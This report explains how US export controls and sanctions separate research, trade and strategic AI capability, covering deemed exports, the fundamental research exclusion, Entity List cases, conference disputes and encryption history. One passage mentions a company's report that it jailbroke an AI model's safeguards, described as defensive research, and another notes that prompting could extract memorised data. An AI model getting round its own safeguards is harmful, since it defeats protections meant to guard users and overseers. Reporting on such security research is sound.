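# Telling research, commercial competition and strategic AI capability apart in export and oversight rules

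## What export controls cover and why research, trade and strategic capability are hard to separate

Export controls are laws that restrict sending goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries or to foreign people. They began with weapons and later spread to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military or intelligence uses. In the United States, the State Department licenses weapons, the Treasury runs sanctions, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles commercial products that could have military uses (Cremean, *AI Export Controls*, 2025). BIS does so through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it issues under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). AI safety laws are newer and work differently, but their drafters also have to restrict dangerous capabilities while leaving ordinary research and trade alone.

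Claude Mythos 5, a model from the US company Anthropic, shows why research, trade and strategic capability are hard to separate. Anthropic developed it through its own research and offered it as a product, and on 12 June 2026 BIS ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals on national security grounds. A research rule would depend on whether Anthropic meant to publish its work, a trade rule on who the customers were, and a strategic technology rule on what the model could do. It is also unclear what the export was. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, the government-relations strategist Hoefer (2026) asks whether it was the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model), the act of running the model, or the capability itself.

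### How an export control works

The EAR cover physical goods, software and "technology", which here means the information needed to develop, make or use something. BIS's *Part 734* defines their scope, which includes everything inside the United States, every item of US origin anywhere in the world, and some foreign products. A foreign product is covered if controlled US content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent for a few heavily restricted destinations. Some foreign products are also covered because a factory made them with US equipment or know-how. If an item is covered, the exporter has to check whether it needs a licence.

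An export is a shipment or transmission out of the country, but BIS also counts it as an export when a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. This is called a deemed export, and it is treated as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. *Deemed Export*, a guide from the SLAC accelerator laboratory at Stanford, gives examples such as letting a foreign colleague read the plans of controlled equipment or training them to use it. The definition of a deemed export excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs. Anyone who hands over a password knowing that it will release controlled technology without permission needs the same authorisation as for the technology itself.

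BIS's *Part 732* reduces the exporter's task to five questions: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. A company that wants to ship a scientific instrument first checks that no other agency has exclusive control over it. (For software or technology, it would also check whether the material is already public.) It then looks for the instrument on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a number, the ECCN, and one or more reasons for control. For example, entry 6A007, which covers instruments for measuring gravity, is controlled for national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism reasons.

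The company then checks those reasons against the Country Chart, a grid of destinations and reasons for control. An X where the destination meets one of the reasons means the company needs a licence, unless it qualifies for one of the EAR's licence exceptions. Items not listed in any entry go into a residual class called EAR99, and their exporters can skip the chart.

Exporters must also check a second group of prohibitions, which applies to everything under the EAR, including EAR99 items. Licence exceptions generally do not lift these prohibitions. Many of them are end-use controls, which require a licence because of who will use an item or what they will use it for. The best known is the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence that BIS usually refuses. A laboratory pump that needs no licence for one university may need one for another university in the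 same city if the second is on the list. BIS also keeps an Unverified List and a Military End-User List.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company, without public rulemaking, by sending it an is-informed letter. A chipmaker might learn from such a letter that a processor it sold freely last week now needs a licence for export to China. For foreign-made items, BIS lets only two senior officials give or direct this notice, and a written version must follow any oral notice within two working days.

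The old idea of a transfer fits model weights well enough, since they are a file, but it fits remote access badly. Someone who copies a model's weights to a server abroad can run the model there for as long as they have the computing power. Remote access means using a model or a chip over the internet without receiving the weights or the hardware. For example, a company in Beijing can rent processors in a Malaysian data centre and use their computing power without the processors leaving Malaysia.

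BIS dealt with part of that gap in November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule puts an end-use control on the chips rather than declaring the rental of computing an export. It also rescinded a January 2025 framework, never enforced, that had placed some model weights on the control list.

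### The tests a regulator can use

Six tests are available for separating what should move freely from what should not, and most actual rules combine several of them.

The first is publication. Software and technology are no longer subject to the EAR once someone has made them public "without restrictions upon [their] further dissemination", in the words of BIS, and posting them on an open website is enough. A related provision, the fundamental research exclusion, exempts results that researchers intend to publish. The test is easy to apply because it is usually clear whether something is public. But public material can still be dangerous, and the test can reward the wrong behaviour. If a laboratory withholds a dangerous result out of caution, the result becomes subject to the EAR, which the laboratory could have avoided by posting it online. BIS has made exceptions for particular cases.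 For example, files that let a computer-controlled machine produce a gun stay under control even after someone puts them online.

A technical threshold replaces that judgement with a number. The remote-access rule applies above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the EAR's measure of chip power (operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation). Such a threshold is predictable, and engineers can check it. But it only approximates danger, so it catches large harmless projects and misses small harmful ones, and it goes out of date as hardware improves. Companies can also arrange their business to stay below it. BIS tried to prevent that by adding together data centres that work as one system. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to consider whether to keep computing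 for customers from China and the other listed places separate.

Governments can also set thresholds by what a model can do, and Hoefer distinguishes two ways of doing this. On an incremental-risk approach, the government controls a model only if it materially adds to what an adversary could already get elsewhere. On a capability-based approach, the government controls any model with the sensitive ability, even if similar models are already available. The first approach keeps controls rare, but the government may be waiting for proof while the capability spreads, and it cannot reverse that spread. The second could reach almost every frontier model. ECRA is closer to the first approach. In the policy statement that opens the Act, which govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense* prints in full, Congress declared that unilateral controls on items widely available from foreign sources are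 generally less effective. This general policy does not settle how much weight officials should give to a rival model that is nearly as good.

Regulators can also restrict exports based on the recipient rather than the item. This suits products that are harmless in most hands, but it depends on knowing who the recipient is. A company on the Entity List can buy through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to foreign firms at least half owned by listed ones, but in November it suspended that change for a year. Recipient-based controls can also restrict people who pose no risk. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it responded to the June order against foreign nationals by switching off Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans.

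End use comes closest to what governments care about, but it is the hardest thing to observe. The exporter has to predict what a customer will do, and the customer may lie or change plans after delivery. BIS wrote the remote-access rule to deal with such changes of plan. A data centre that begins supplying significant computing to the restricted companies after the sale must get a licence at that point, even if the original sale needed none. A nervous exporter can easily avoid these problems by refusing any customer who looks complicated, but legitimate trade is then lost even though BIS has not refused a licence.

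The purpose of the work is separate from how the recipient uses the result. BIS exempts from control information that a university teaches in a catalogue course, and some technology that engineers share to write a published technical standard. In the remote-access rule, it also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products or posts for users of shops and social networks, because it does not see the same security threat in them. But a purpose is easy to claim, and one piece of work may serve several. The June order followed another company's report that it had "jailbroken" Mythos, or got around its safeguards. According to Hoefer, at least one security researcher who saw the work called it defensive research. Both descriptions can be true, because finding a way past a safeguard is a step in both attacking a system and repairing it.

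Finally, a government can take a middle course between a ban and free trade by allowing a transaction on conditions. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register does this for certain chips going to China. For instance, shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume that goes to US customers for use in the United States, and the buyer must screen its own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users. Such conditions leave much of the policing to a buyer who already has the goods and may profit from ignoring violations. The private contract between buyer and seller matters little by itself, because ECRA requires the President to apply controls "without regard to the nature of the underlying transaction".

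### Why the boundary is contested

General-purpose AI has no separate military version. A fighter jet is a weapon by design, so the State Department can license it as one. Cremean lists commercial systems that cannot be classified so simply. Drones that monitor crops can also scout for an army, and models that help to design drugs may help to design biochemical weapons. Software trained to recognise harmless flying objects can learn to recognise incoming missiles if it is given different data. She compares these systems to ammonium nitrate, which goes into both fertiliser and improvised bombs and which farmers can still buy. She argues that the possibility of misuse cannot by itself justify a strict control. Regulators have to weigh it against commercial value and the chance that an adversary will get the item anyway.

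That argument is strongest for cheap drones and openly available software, where the parts are sold worldwide. It is weaker for a leading model whose weights one company keeps private, because the government may be able to deny access for a time. Doing so would still deny the model to hospitals as well as weapons laboratories.

A second difficulty is that the law treats economic strength as part of national security. ECRA's policy statement allows export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only to the extent necessary. It lists military superiority and a stronger defence industry among the purposes of these controls. It also states that national security requires the United States to "maintain its leadership in the science, technology, engineering, and manufacturing sectors", and that "[s]uch leadership requires that United States persons are competitive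 in global markets." The government may use its powers under the Act only to further all these objectives.

Both sides of a dispute over a chip sale can therefore argue from national security. Opponents cite the computing power that a rival's military would gain, while supporters cite the revenue that pays for the next generation of American chips and the foreign customers who would otherwise turn to a competitor. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021), a study for Congress, describes balancing security and export competitiveness as a problem several decades old. AI has increased what is at stake for both. In announcing the remote-access rule, BIS (2026) promised in one sentence to promote American technology worldwide "for legitimate commercial purposes" and to stop others from exploiting it against the United States.

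The people who understand the technology best also have a financial stake in the rule. Under ECRA, the search for critical technologies should draw on industry and academia as well as government. In the Mythos case, the order followed a report from another company, and Anthropic replied that other models could do the same things. That may well be true, but Anthropic also had an interest in officials believing it, and checking it takes detailed, current knowledge of models worldwide. Hoefer doubts that the agencies have that knowledge, and suspects that they will gradually move towards capability-based controls because those are easier to administer. The government does have some expertise, since its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models before release under agreements with the major laboratories. But Hoefer notes the lack of a published standard linking particular test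 results to particular restrictions.

The same dependence appears in ordinary rulemaking. The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026, with comments open until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggested that industry consider commenting on the 12,000,000 threshold and the method of adding data centres together. Data centre operators know better than almost anyone how much computing a given customer needs and what it could do with more, but they also have a commercial interest in the rule because they sell that computing.

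## University research and the rule that open publication is free

The publication test in US export law grew out of a Cold War argument about universities. Officials feared that the Soviet bloc was collecting American research for its armed forces. In 1982 the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study of whether scientific information needed controls. The study panel, chaired by former Cornell University president Dale Corson, concluded that a significant amount of US technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that only a minor part of it had come through universities and open scientific communication.

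The Reagan administration made that finding policy in September 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design, production and product use, whose results are ordinarily restricted for commercial or security reasons. The definition therefore depends on what researchers do with their results rather than on how dangerous the subject is, so even a theorem that helps to guide missiles can be fundamental research.

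The directive also limits the government to classification when national security requires control over such work. An agency must decide whether to classify the research before it awards the grant or contract, and must review its awards periodically after that. This was meant to prevent agencies from restricting unclassified research, but the policy ends with an exception for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", and export control laws are statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that a careful reading of the directive and its cover memorandum revealed a loophole for the administration. The Defense Department later reaffirmed the policy to its contracting officials in a memorandum that the Association of American Universities published as *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be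 Unrestricted*.

NSDD-189 covers only research with federal funding. For work that a company pays for, universities depend on the EAR.

### How researchers keep or lose the exclusion

The rule that open publication is free comes mainly from two provisions of Part 734, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. Section 734.7 covers published information, including material in libraries, on open websites or in conference talks. It also treats a manuscript intended for publication as published once the author sends it to co-authors, editors or reviewers, in the United States or abroad, or to the organisers of an open conference or other researchers doing fundamental research.

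Section 734.8, the fundamental research exclusion, exempts technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Its definition of fundamental research follows the directive's but adds mathematics, and it requires that the researchers "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". The definition does not require a university or public money, so a company laboratory that publishes its work can also qualify.

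Researchers can lose the exclusion by signing a contract that limits their right to publish, because results count as intended for publication only if the researchers are free to publish them without restriction. A sponsor may still delay a paper briefly to protect patent rights, or review it to make sure it does not disclose confidential information the sponsor supplied. If the sponsor can refuse publication for other reasons, the results fall under the EAR until that power ends.

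Limits on foreign participants can have the same effect. Berkeley Lab, a US Energy Department laboratory in California, tells its scientists that the exclusion applies only if they have not agreed to publication approval or to citizenship-based limits on who may join the team. The BIS regulation addresses such limits less directly, as an example of the security controls that the government may attach to research it funds. Results of that research still qualify for the exclusion once the researchers have satisfied the controls and are free to publish. For a company contract, Berkeley Lab's stricter reading rests on the general condition that researchers accept no restrictions for proprietary or security reasons.

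The exclusion covers only the results of research. If a company gives a laboratory controlled technology to work with, that technology stays controlled. Equipment is not exempt either, so a university that wants to send an advanced chip to a partner in Beijing has to check the licence rules, even if both publish their work openly.

### A model trained under a company contract

Suppose a university group in the United States trains a model to predict how heat-resistant coatings on jet engine parts will fail. An engine maker pays for the project, and the group includes doctoral students from China and India. The control list covers some technology for applying such coatings, so if the group's results are subject to the EAR, showing them to the students could be a deemed export that needs a licence.

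| Contract and plan | Paper | Code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company may delay publication briefly for patents; group will publish everything | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR |
| Same contract; group will publish the paper and code but keep the weights | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR | Subject to the EAR once the group decides to keep them |
| Company may refuse publication | Subject to the EAR until that power ends | Same as the paper | Same as the paper |
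| Company allows publication but admits only US citizens to the team | Probably subject to the EAR until published | Same as the paper | Same as the paper |
| Company supplies controlled test data; group will publish everything | Outside the EAR if it leaves those data out | Outside the EAR if it leaves those data out | Unclear if the model has memorised the data |

The group's reason for withholding the weights makes no difference. Under BIS's note to section 734.8, results become subject to the EAR "[o]nce a decision is made" to keep them restricted or proprietary. The Chinese student could copy the weights freely before that decision, but afterwards the group must determine whether she needs a licence.

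She may well not need a licence, since many items under the EAR can go to most destinations without one. BIS has rescinded its 2025 control on model weights (which had exempted published weights anyway), so the answer would probably depend on whether these weights count as technology for applying the coatings. Weights that predict when a coating will crack are different from instructions for making one, but an engineer could query the model thousands of times and use the results to work towards a good recipe. The definitions leave unclear how much of a recipe must be recoverable this way for the weights to count as technology.

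If the group keeps the code private, letting the student read the source code may be a deemed export, but letting her run the compiled program is not, because the definition of a deemed export excludes object code. E-mailing the compiled program to Shanghai would still be an export.

If the company can refuse publication, drafts are subject to the EAR until it approves the paper, which is then free. If approval takes eight months, the university needs a licence for any controlled coating technology in the drafts its students read during that time. BIS used to print worked answers to such questions, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) includes one about sending doctoral research abroad. The student needed no licence if the research was fundamental. Otherwise, she needed a licence or a licence exception before a copy left the country.

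The Chinese student may need a licence to open the company's test data but not to read the paper her colleagues wrote from it. The status of the model's weights is less clear, because models can memorise parts of their training data. If prompting the model can extract the company's furnace settings, then publishing the weights arguably publishes those settings too. The problem does not arise if the company plans to publish the dataset, because data sent to fundamental researchers with that intention already count as published.

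### The conviction of a professor

J. Reece Roth, a plasma researcher at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for sharing research data with his students, although under different rules. He worked on a project that Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a small Knoxville company, was carrying out for the US Air Force to control the flight of military drones with plasma devices. Roth gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to technical data from the project. In 2006 he took project documents to China and had another paper e-mailed to him there, even though the university's export control officer had warned him that the work was restricted.

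In 2008 a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, wire fraud and exporting defence data and services without a licence, and he received a four-year sentence. On appeal, in *United States v. Roth* (2011), he argued that the government had to prove he knew the data were on the US Munitions List, the State Department's list of military items. The Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals disagreed and upheld the conviction, holding that it was enough that he knew his conduct was unlawful.

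The case arose under the Arms Export Control Act and the State Department's arms regulations, not the EAR. Those regulations have their own exemption for fundamental research at universities, and researchers can lose that exemption too by accepting limits on publication. *Roth* is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to the coatings group, whose work is commercial and whose students might not need a licence. The case is still relevant to universities because Roth sold nothing to a foreign government, and much of the illegal export consisted of letting his own research assistants work on the project.

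### Listing a research institute

The Entity List restricts exports according to who receives them. In January 2025 BIS added Zhipu, a Beijing company that develops large language models, and nine related companies. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), they advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". The stated ground is the research itself, since the notice mentions no weapon, military customer or purchase.

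In March 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 80 organisations from several countries to its Entity List, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute (*Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities*, 2025). In *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), BIS accused BAAI and a related company, without publishing evidence, of acquiring or trying to acquire US items to support military modernisation, and of developing large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes".

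Getting onto the list is much easier than getting off it. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury adds an organisation by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote, so any one department can block a removal. To list an organisation, the committee needs reasonable cause to believe, "based on specific and articulable facts", that it is, or may become, involved in activities against US security or foreign policy interests. BIS does not have to invite public comment before adding an organisation.

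Both organisations objected. Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese AI Academy Asks to Be Removed From Entity List* (2025) reported that BAAI asked BIS to take it off the list and called AI a shared resource for humanity, comparable to electricity. Zhipu said in a statement, reproduced by the newsletter Geopolitechs (2025), that the decision lacked any factual basis. It predicted no material effect on its business because it already had the core technology for large models. It also described itself as having grown out of research at Tsinghua University. That is an ordinary history for a technology company, but for an American official it is also an example of university research turning into something the United States wants to restrict.

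The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to send BAAI any item subject to the EAR, and it presumes that it will refuse. BAAI's entry also covers certain foreign-made products, such as some chips produced with US technology, while Zhipu's January entry did not. However, BIS confirmed in a published answer that collaboration limited to fundamental research "cannot be subject to the Entity List's licensing requirements". An American professor can write a paper with a BAAI scientist, and BAAI can download any openly published US model. But if the professor sends that scientist unpublished code that she plans to sell, she may need a licence, which BIS would probably refuse.

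Officials also use the list to encourage research. In the rule that listed Zhipu, BIS removed three Indian bodies, including the Bhabha Atomic Research Center, to make joint research and energy cooperation easier. India had openly tested nuclear weapons, and BIS acknowledged as much in the notice. A place on the list thus reflects US relations with a country as well as what a laboratory does. (More recent proposals would list Chinese laboratories for distillation, or training a model on the outputs of another company's model.)

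### Huawei's peer reviewers

Publishers have sometimes applied the Entity List more strictly than the law requires. BIS added the telecommunications company Huawei and 68 affiliates to the list in May 2019. Six days later IEEE, an engineering society based in New York, issued guidance that stopped employees of these companies from editing its journals or reviewing papers. IEEE's lawyers evidently worried that sending an unpublished manuscript to a Huawei engineer might count as an export.

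Chinese academics reacted within days. The China Computer Federation suspended cooperation with IEEE's publications division, according to siliconindia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*. Editage's *IEEE revokes shortlived ban on Huawei employees from peer reviewing manuscripts* reports that Haixia Zhang, a Peking University professor, resigned from the editorial boards of two IEEE journals in protest.

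IEEE asked the Commerce Department for a clarification and lifted the ban on 2 June, as Sixth Tone's *IEEE Walks Back Restrictions on Huawei-Affiliated Scientists* (2019) reported. In *A message from the IEEE President*, Moura (2019) explained that the society had acted quickly to protect its volunteers from possible penalties. The rule that settled the matter dated from 2016, when BIS added the sentence about sending manuscripts to "domestic or foreign" reviewers to section 734.7.

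IEEE's new guidance (2019) shows how far the publication test reaches. Employees of a listed company could submit and review papers, speak at open conferences and join technical e-mail lists with public archives. But IEEE warned its members that technical messages to a listed company's employee might still fall under the EAR, and it declined to advise on private conversations. Two engineers who could freely discuss a result at an open conference might therefore need legal advice before discussing it in private.

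### NeurIPS and the sanctions lists

A similar dispute broke out in March 2026 over NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference run by a foundation registered in California. The handbook for authors, published on 23 March, stated that US law prohibited the foundation from providing services, including peer review and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions, so it could not accept their papers. The handbook linked to a government database of sanctioned organisations.

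Accounts differ on what the database contained. WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* reported that it included BIS's Entity List and a list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* and the analysis *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026) both identified it as the search tool of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that runs US sanctions. If they are right, the database probably did not include the Entity List, since the Commerce Department maintains that list.

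OFAC's tool combines lists with different legal effects. Americans may not deal with Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), whose assets the Treasury freezes. A separate list of Chinese military-industrial companies only stops Americans from trading in those companies' securities. Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC are on the securities list, but a ban on buying Huawei's bonds does not restrict reviewing a Huawei researcher's paper. By linking to the whole tool, the foundation appeared to exclude both groups.

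The response was faster and broader than in 2019. The China Computer Federation and the Chinese Association of Automation urged their members not to submit papers to NeurIPS or work with it, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's main federation of scientific societies, accused the conference of "injecting political hegemony into academic exchange". At least six scholars, not all of them in China, publicly declined invitations to serve as area chairs, who oversee paper reviews. Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois, who had done the job every year since 2020, asked why NeurIPS was the only major machine learning venue with such a policy.

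On 27 March the organisers apologised. The statement on the website of NeurIPS (2026) blames a miscommunication with the foundation's lawyers for a link that covered far more than the law required. The revised rule, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only SDNs and anyone whom the foundation "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN". It expressly allows submissions from institutions in the other sanctions categories, so Huawei's researchers could submit. (The page puts OFAC in the State Department, which does not inspire confidence in the legal review.)

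The apology did not end the boycott. In its *Statement* (2026), also dated 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) said it would no longer fund travel to the conference or count its 2026 papers as representative achievements in applications for CAST funding. Chinese academic societies could still evaluate the papers and recognise their influence. CAST still held that position in April, when The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) described Chinese researchers still arguing about whether to submit. One former area chair said many of his peers had decided against it, fearing that a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. The conference opens in Sydney on 6 December, with smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris.

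The 2019 fix was of little use here because IEEE could rely on the EAR's publication rules, which do not apply to the Treasury sanctions NeurIPS was interpreting. A helpful precedent dates from 2004, when OFAC reversed a ruling that would have made journals seek permission to edit papers from embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* also cites a 2024 settlement in which OFAC accepted, on narrow conditions, that letting a sanctioned person speak at a public conference is not a prohibited service. But no court has decided whether peer review for an SDN is a prohibited service. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the organisers could at least have said whether they had asked OFAC for a waiver.

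### Tighter research security or more openness

People who want tighter rules can argue that the Corson panel's finding described universities in 1982, when a scientific paper usually needed long industrial development before it could lead to a weapon. In AI that development can be very short. A group may post a paper, its code and a working model on the same day, and everyone who downloads them has the result as well as the idea behind it. The White House said in 1985 that "a more significant problem may well develop" as universities worked more closely with government and industry.

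They also object to paying for a rival's research. In its 2024 report *CCP on the Quad*, the House select committee on China counted nearly 9,000 papers with Chinese co-authors that had support from the Defense Department or US intelligence agencies. That figure doesn't measure harm, since most of those papers were public and Chinese readers would have had access to them anyway. But co-authors also learn things that never reach the paper, such as which approaches failed and how to make the equipment work. Researchers also pass on skills at conferences. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top-tier sponsor of NeurIPS 2025 in San Diego and had a recruiting booth there, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

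Defenders of openness reply that, although the White House worried in 1985 about knowledge flowing out, the United States now has a great deal to learn from China. According to one analysis cited by The Wire China, China overtook the United States in the number of papers at NeurIPS in 2025, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor. Corresponding authors in China accounted for 40 per cent of the 40,000 articles that the Association for Computing Machinery published that year, twice the 2020 figure. Paper counts don't measure quality, but Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, points to techniques from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models that changed practice across the industry. American laboratories could adopt those techniques because the Chinese companies had published them.

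Openness also attracts researchers from abroad. Paul Triolo, who studies US-China relations at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told WIRED that it serves US interests when Chinese researchers come to NeurIPS. A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that he now finds it very hard to get any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. He blamed a general tendency to overreact "in order to be on the safe side". Visa restrictions and the memory of the China Initiative also contribute. The initiative was a counter-espionage programme under the first Trump administration that ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage.

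It is less clear how far the two research communities have separated. Chinese and American researchers were each other's main partners in AI between 2010 and 2021, with 64,325 joint publications in one database cited by MERICS, a German institute for research on China. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that the partnership peaked in 2019 and that two clusters have been forming since, one around each country. But an earlier WIRED analysis found that collaboration on NeurIPS papers had largely continued. Both findings may be right, because researchers who publish at a leading conference are more likely than most to have partners abroad they want to keep.

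The case for restriction is weakest for finished papers. Once a paper is public, keeping a Huawei engineer from reviewing it or a Chinese company from presenting it does not keep its contents secret. The case is stronger for unpublished methods, controlled data and hardware, but those are already outside the exclusion, and a cautious university can control them without turning away papers. Much of the damage in the IEEE and NeurIPS disputes came from lawyers who restricted more than the law required, to be safe. Commerce and the Treasury could prevent some of that with little effort by publishing clear answers before conferences have to guess.

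Chinese institutions are preparing for the next dispute. In the weeks after the NeurIPS apology, CAST and other national bodies approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences to discuss how their events could compete with international ones.

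## Encryption research, from the 1970s to the NSA's request of 2026

American cryptographers clashed with the government over publication and export law eight years before the Reagan administration issued NSDD-189. Encryption turns a message into text that only someone with the right key can read. Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious research on it. In the United States, this was mainly done by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a method that let two people who had never met agree on a secret key over an open line. Three MIT researchers followed in 1977 with RSA, which became one of the foundations of internet security. Banks and computer companies had obvious uses for this work, as did the foreign governments whose messages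 the NSA was trying to read.

### The 1977 letter and voluntary review

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the engineering society IEEE, wrote to its publications staff to warn that the State Department's arms regulations covered encryption. He said the society and its authors might therefore be breaking export law when they published cryptography papers or presented them at international meetings, including one at Cornell University that October. Meyer wrote as a private person, but the journal *Science* soon reported that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own.

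The letter still had an effect. Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that the university would defend him if the government prosecuted, but could not promise the same for his students Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig. Hellman gave their talks at Cornell while they stood beside him. The MIT group held back copies of the RSA paper that thousands of *Scientific American* readers had requested, and did not begin mailing them until December. The government brought no charges.

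Meyer's reading of the regulations had some basis, because they exempted published data but made authors responsible for getting government approval before publishing. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the President's science adviser that it considered requiring approval for cryptographic ideas developed by private scientists an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a government restriction on speech before publication. The State Department left the wording in place for several more years.

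Patent law gave the NSA another way to intervene. Also in 1978, the Patent Office placed a secrecy order on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. Davida could have gone to prison for discussing the device. The government lifted the order within months, after the university protested.

The NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, wanted a more regular arrangement. In a rare public speech in 1979, he said that open publication on cryptography could damage the agency's ability both to read foreign messages and to protect American ones. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, then set up a study group whose members included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's general counsel. The NSA asked the group to consider a law letting the government review papers on a core of sensitive topics before publication and stop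 the most harmful ones.

In February 1981 the group recommended voluntary review instead. The NSA would tell cryptographers which topics concerned it and invite them to send in manuscripts. It would reply promptly and explain any changes it wanted, as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the President's science adviser would choose three from names supplied by the National Academy of Sciences. Nobody would have to submit a paper, and neither authors nor journals would have to follow the agency's advice.

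Davida dissented, arguing that civilian computer systems needed good encryption and that public research was the way to get it. Cryptography also overlaps with number theory and much of computer science, so reviewers would find it hard to keep to a narrow field. Even a voluntary system could discourage people from working on subjects the NSA disliked. He thought the agency should protect its advantage by doing better research than everyone else.

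Some authors sent in papers and others ignored the system. An incident in 1989 showed that an informal request could achieve little once a draft was circulating. Merkle, by then at Xerox, had designed some new ciphers, and the NSA asked the company not to publish his paper. Xerox agreed, but someone passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

### PGP and the 1996 transfer to Commerce

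By the early 1990s encryption was part of ordinary software, but the State Department still licensed it as a munition. From 1992 companies could get quick approval for mass-market products with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit one. Netscape offered two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit encryption for Americans and one with 40-bit encryption for almost everyone else.

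Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free encryption program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) in June 1991. Other people put it on the internet, and copies soon appeared abroad. In 1993 the Customs Service began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. He had not sent the program abroad himself, so prosecutors would probably have had to argue that giving it to people who might upload it counted as exporting it. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or giving a reason.

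Export rules were looser for print than for software. In 1994 the State Department decided that Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* could be exported freely, but that a floppy disk containing source code from the book needed a licence. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program from them.

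In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's, and the new rules took effect on 30 December. Encryption designed for military use stayed with State. The move recognised encryption as a dual-use technology, but Clinton's order withheld two of the usual benefits. Officials did not have to relax a control because similar products were sold abroad, and the exemption for published material did not cover encryption software in electronic form. A program that could be exported in print without a licence could therefore need one if it was posted on a website. The government said it controlled software for what it did, rather than for any information it contained.

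The Commerce Department also let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, a system through which officials with legal authority could obtain a user's key.

### How trade moved the line

Foreign customers had little reason to buy encryption weaker than the American version, or that gave US officials a way in. In 1996 the National Research Council, in a study requested by Congress, concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the costs and recommended making 56-bit products easy to export. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Many may have been poor, but at least 167 used strong, well-known ciphers. More than half of the House of Representatives sponsored a bill to remove most of the controls.

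The government gave way in steps. At the end of 1998 it dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products and let banks and some other industries buy stronger ones. Then, on 14 January 2000, Commerce largely abandoned key length as the dividing line. After a single technical review, a company could export encryption of any strength to most private customers, and could sell retail products to foreign governments too. Programmers could post free source code online if they sent the government the web address, and they did not have to check who downloaded it. Restrictions remained for countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism and for some sales to foreign governments. (Since 2021, most people posting source code for standard encryption have not needed to send the address either.)

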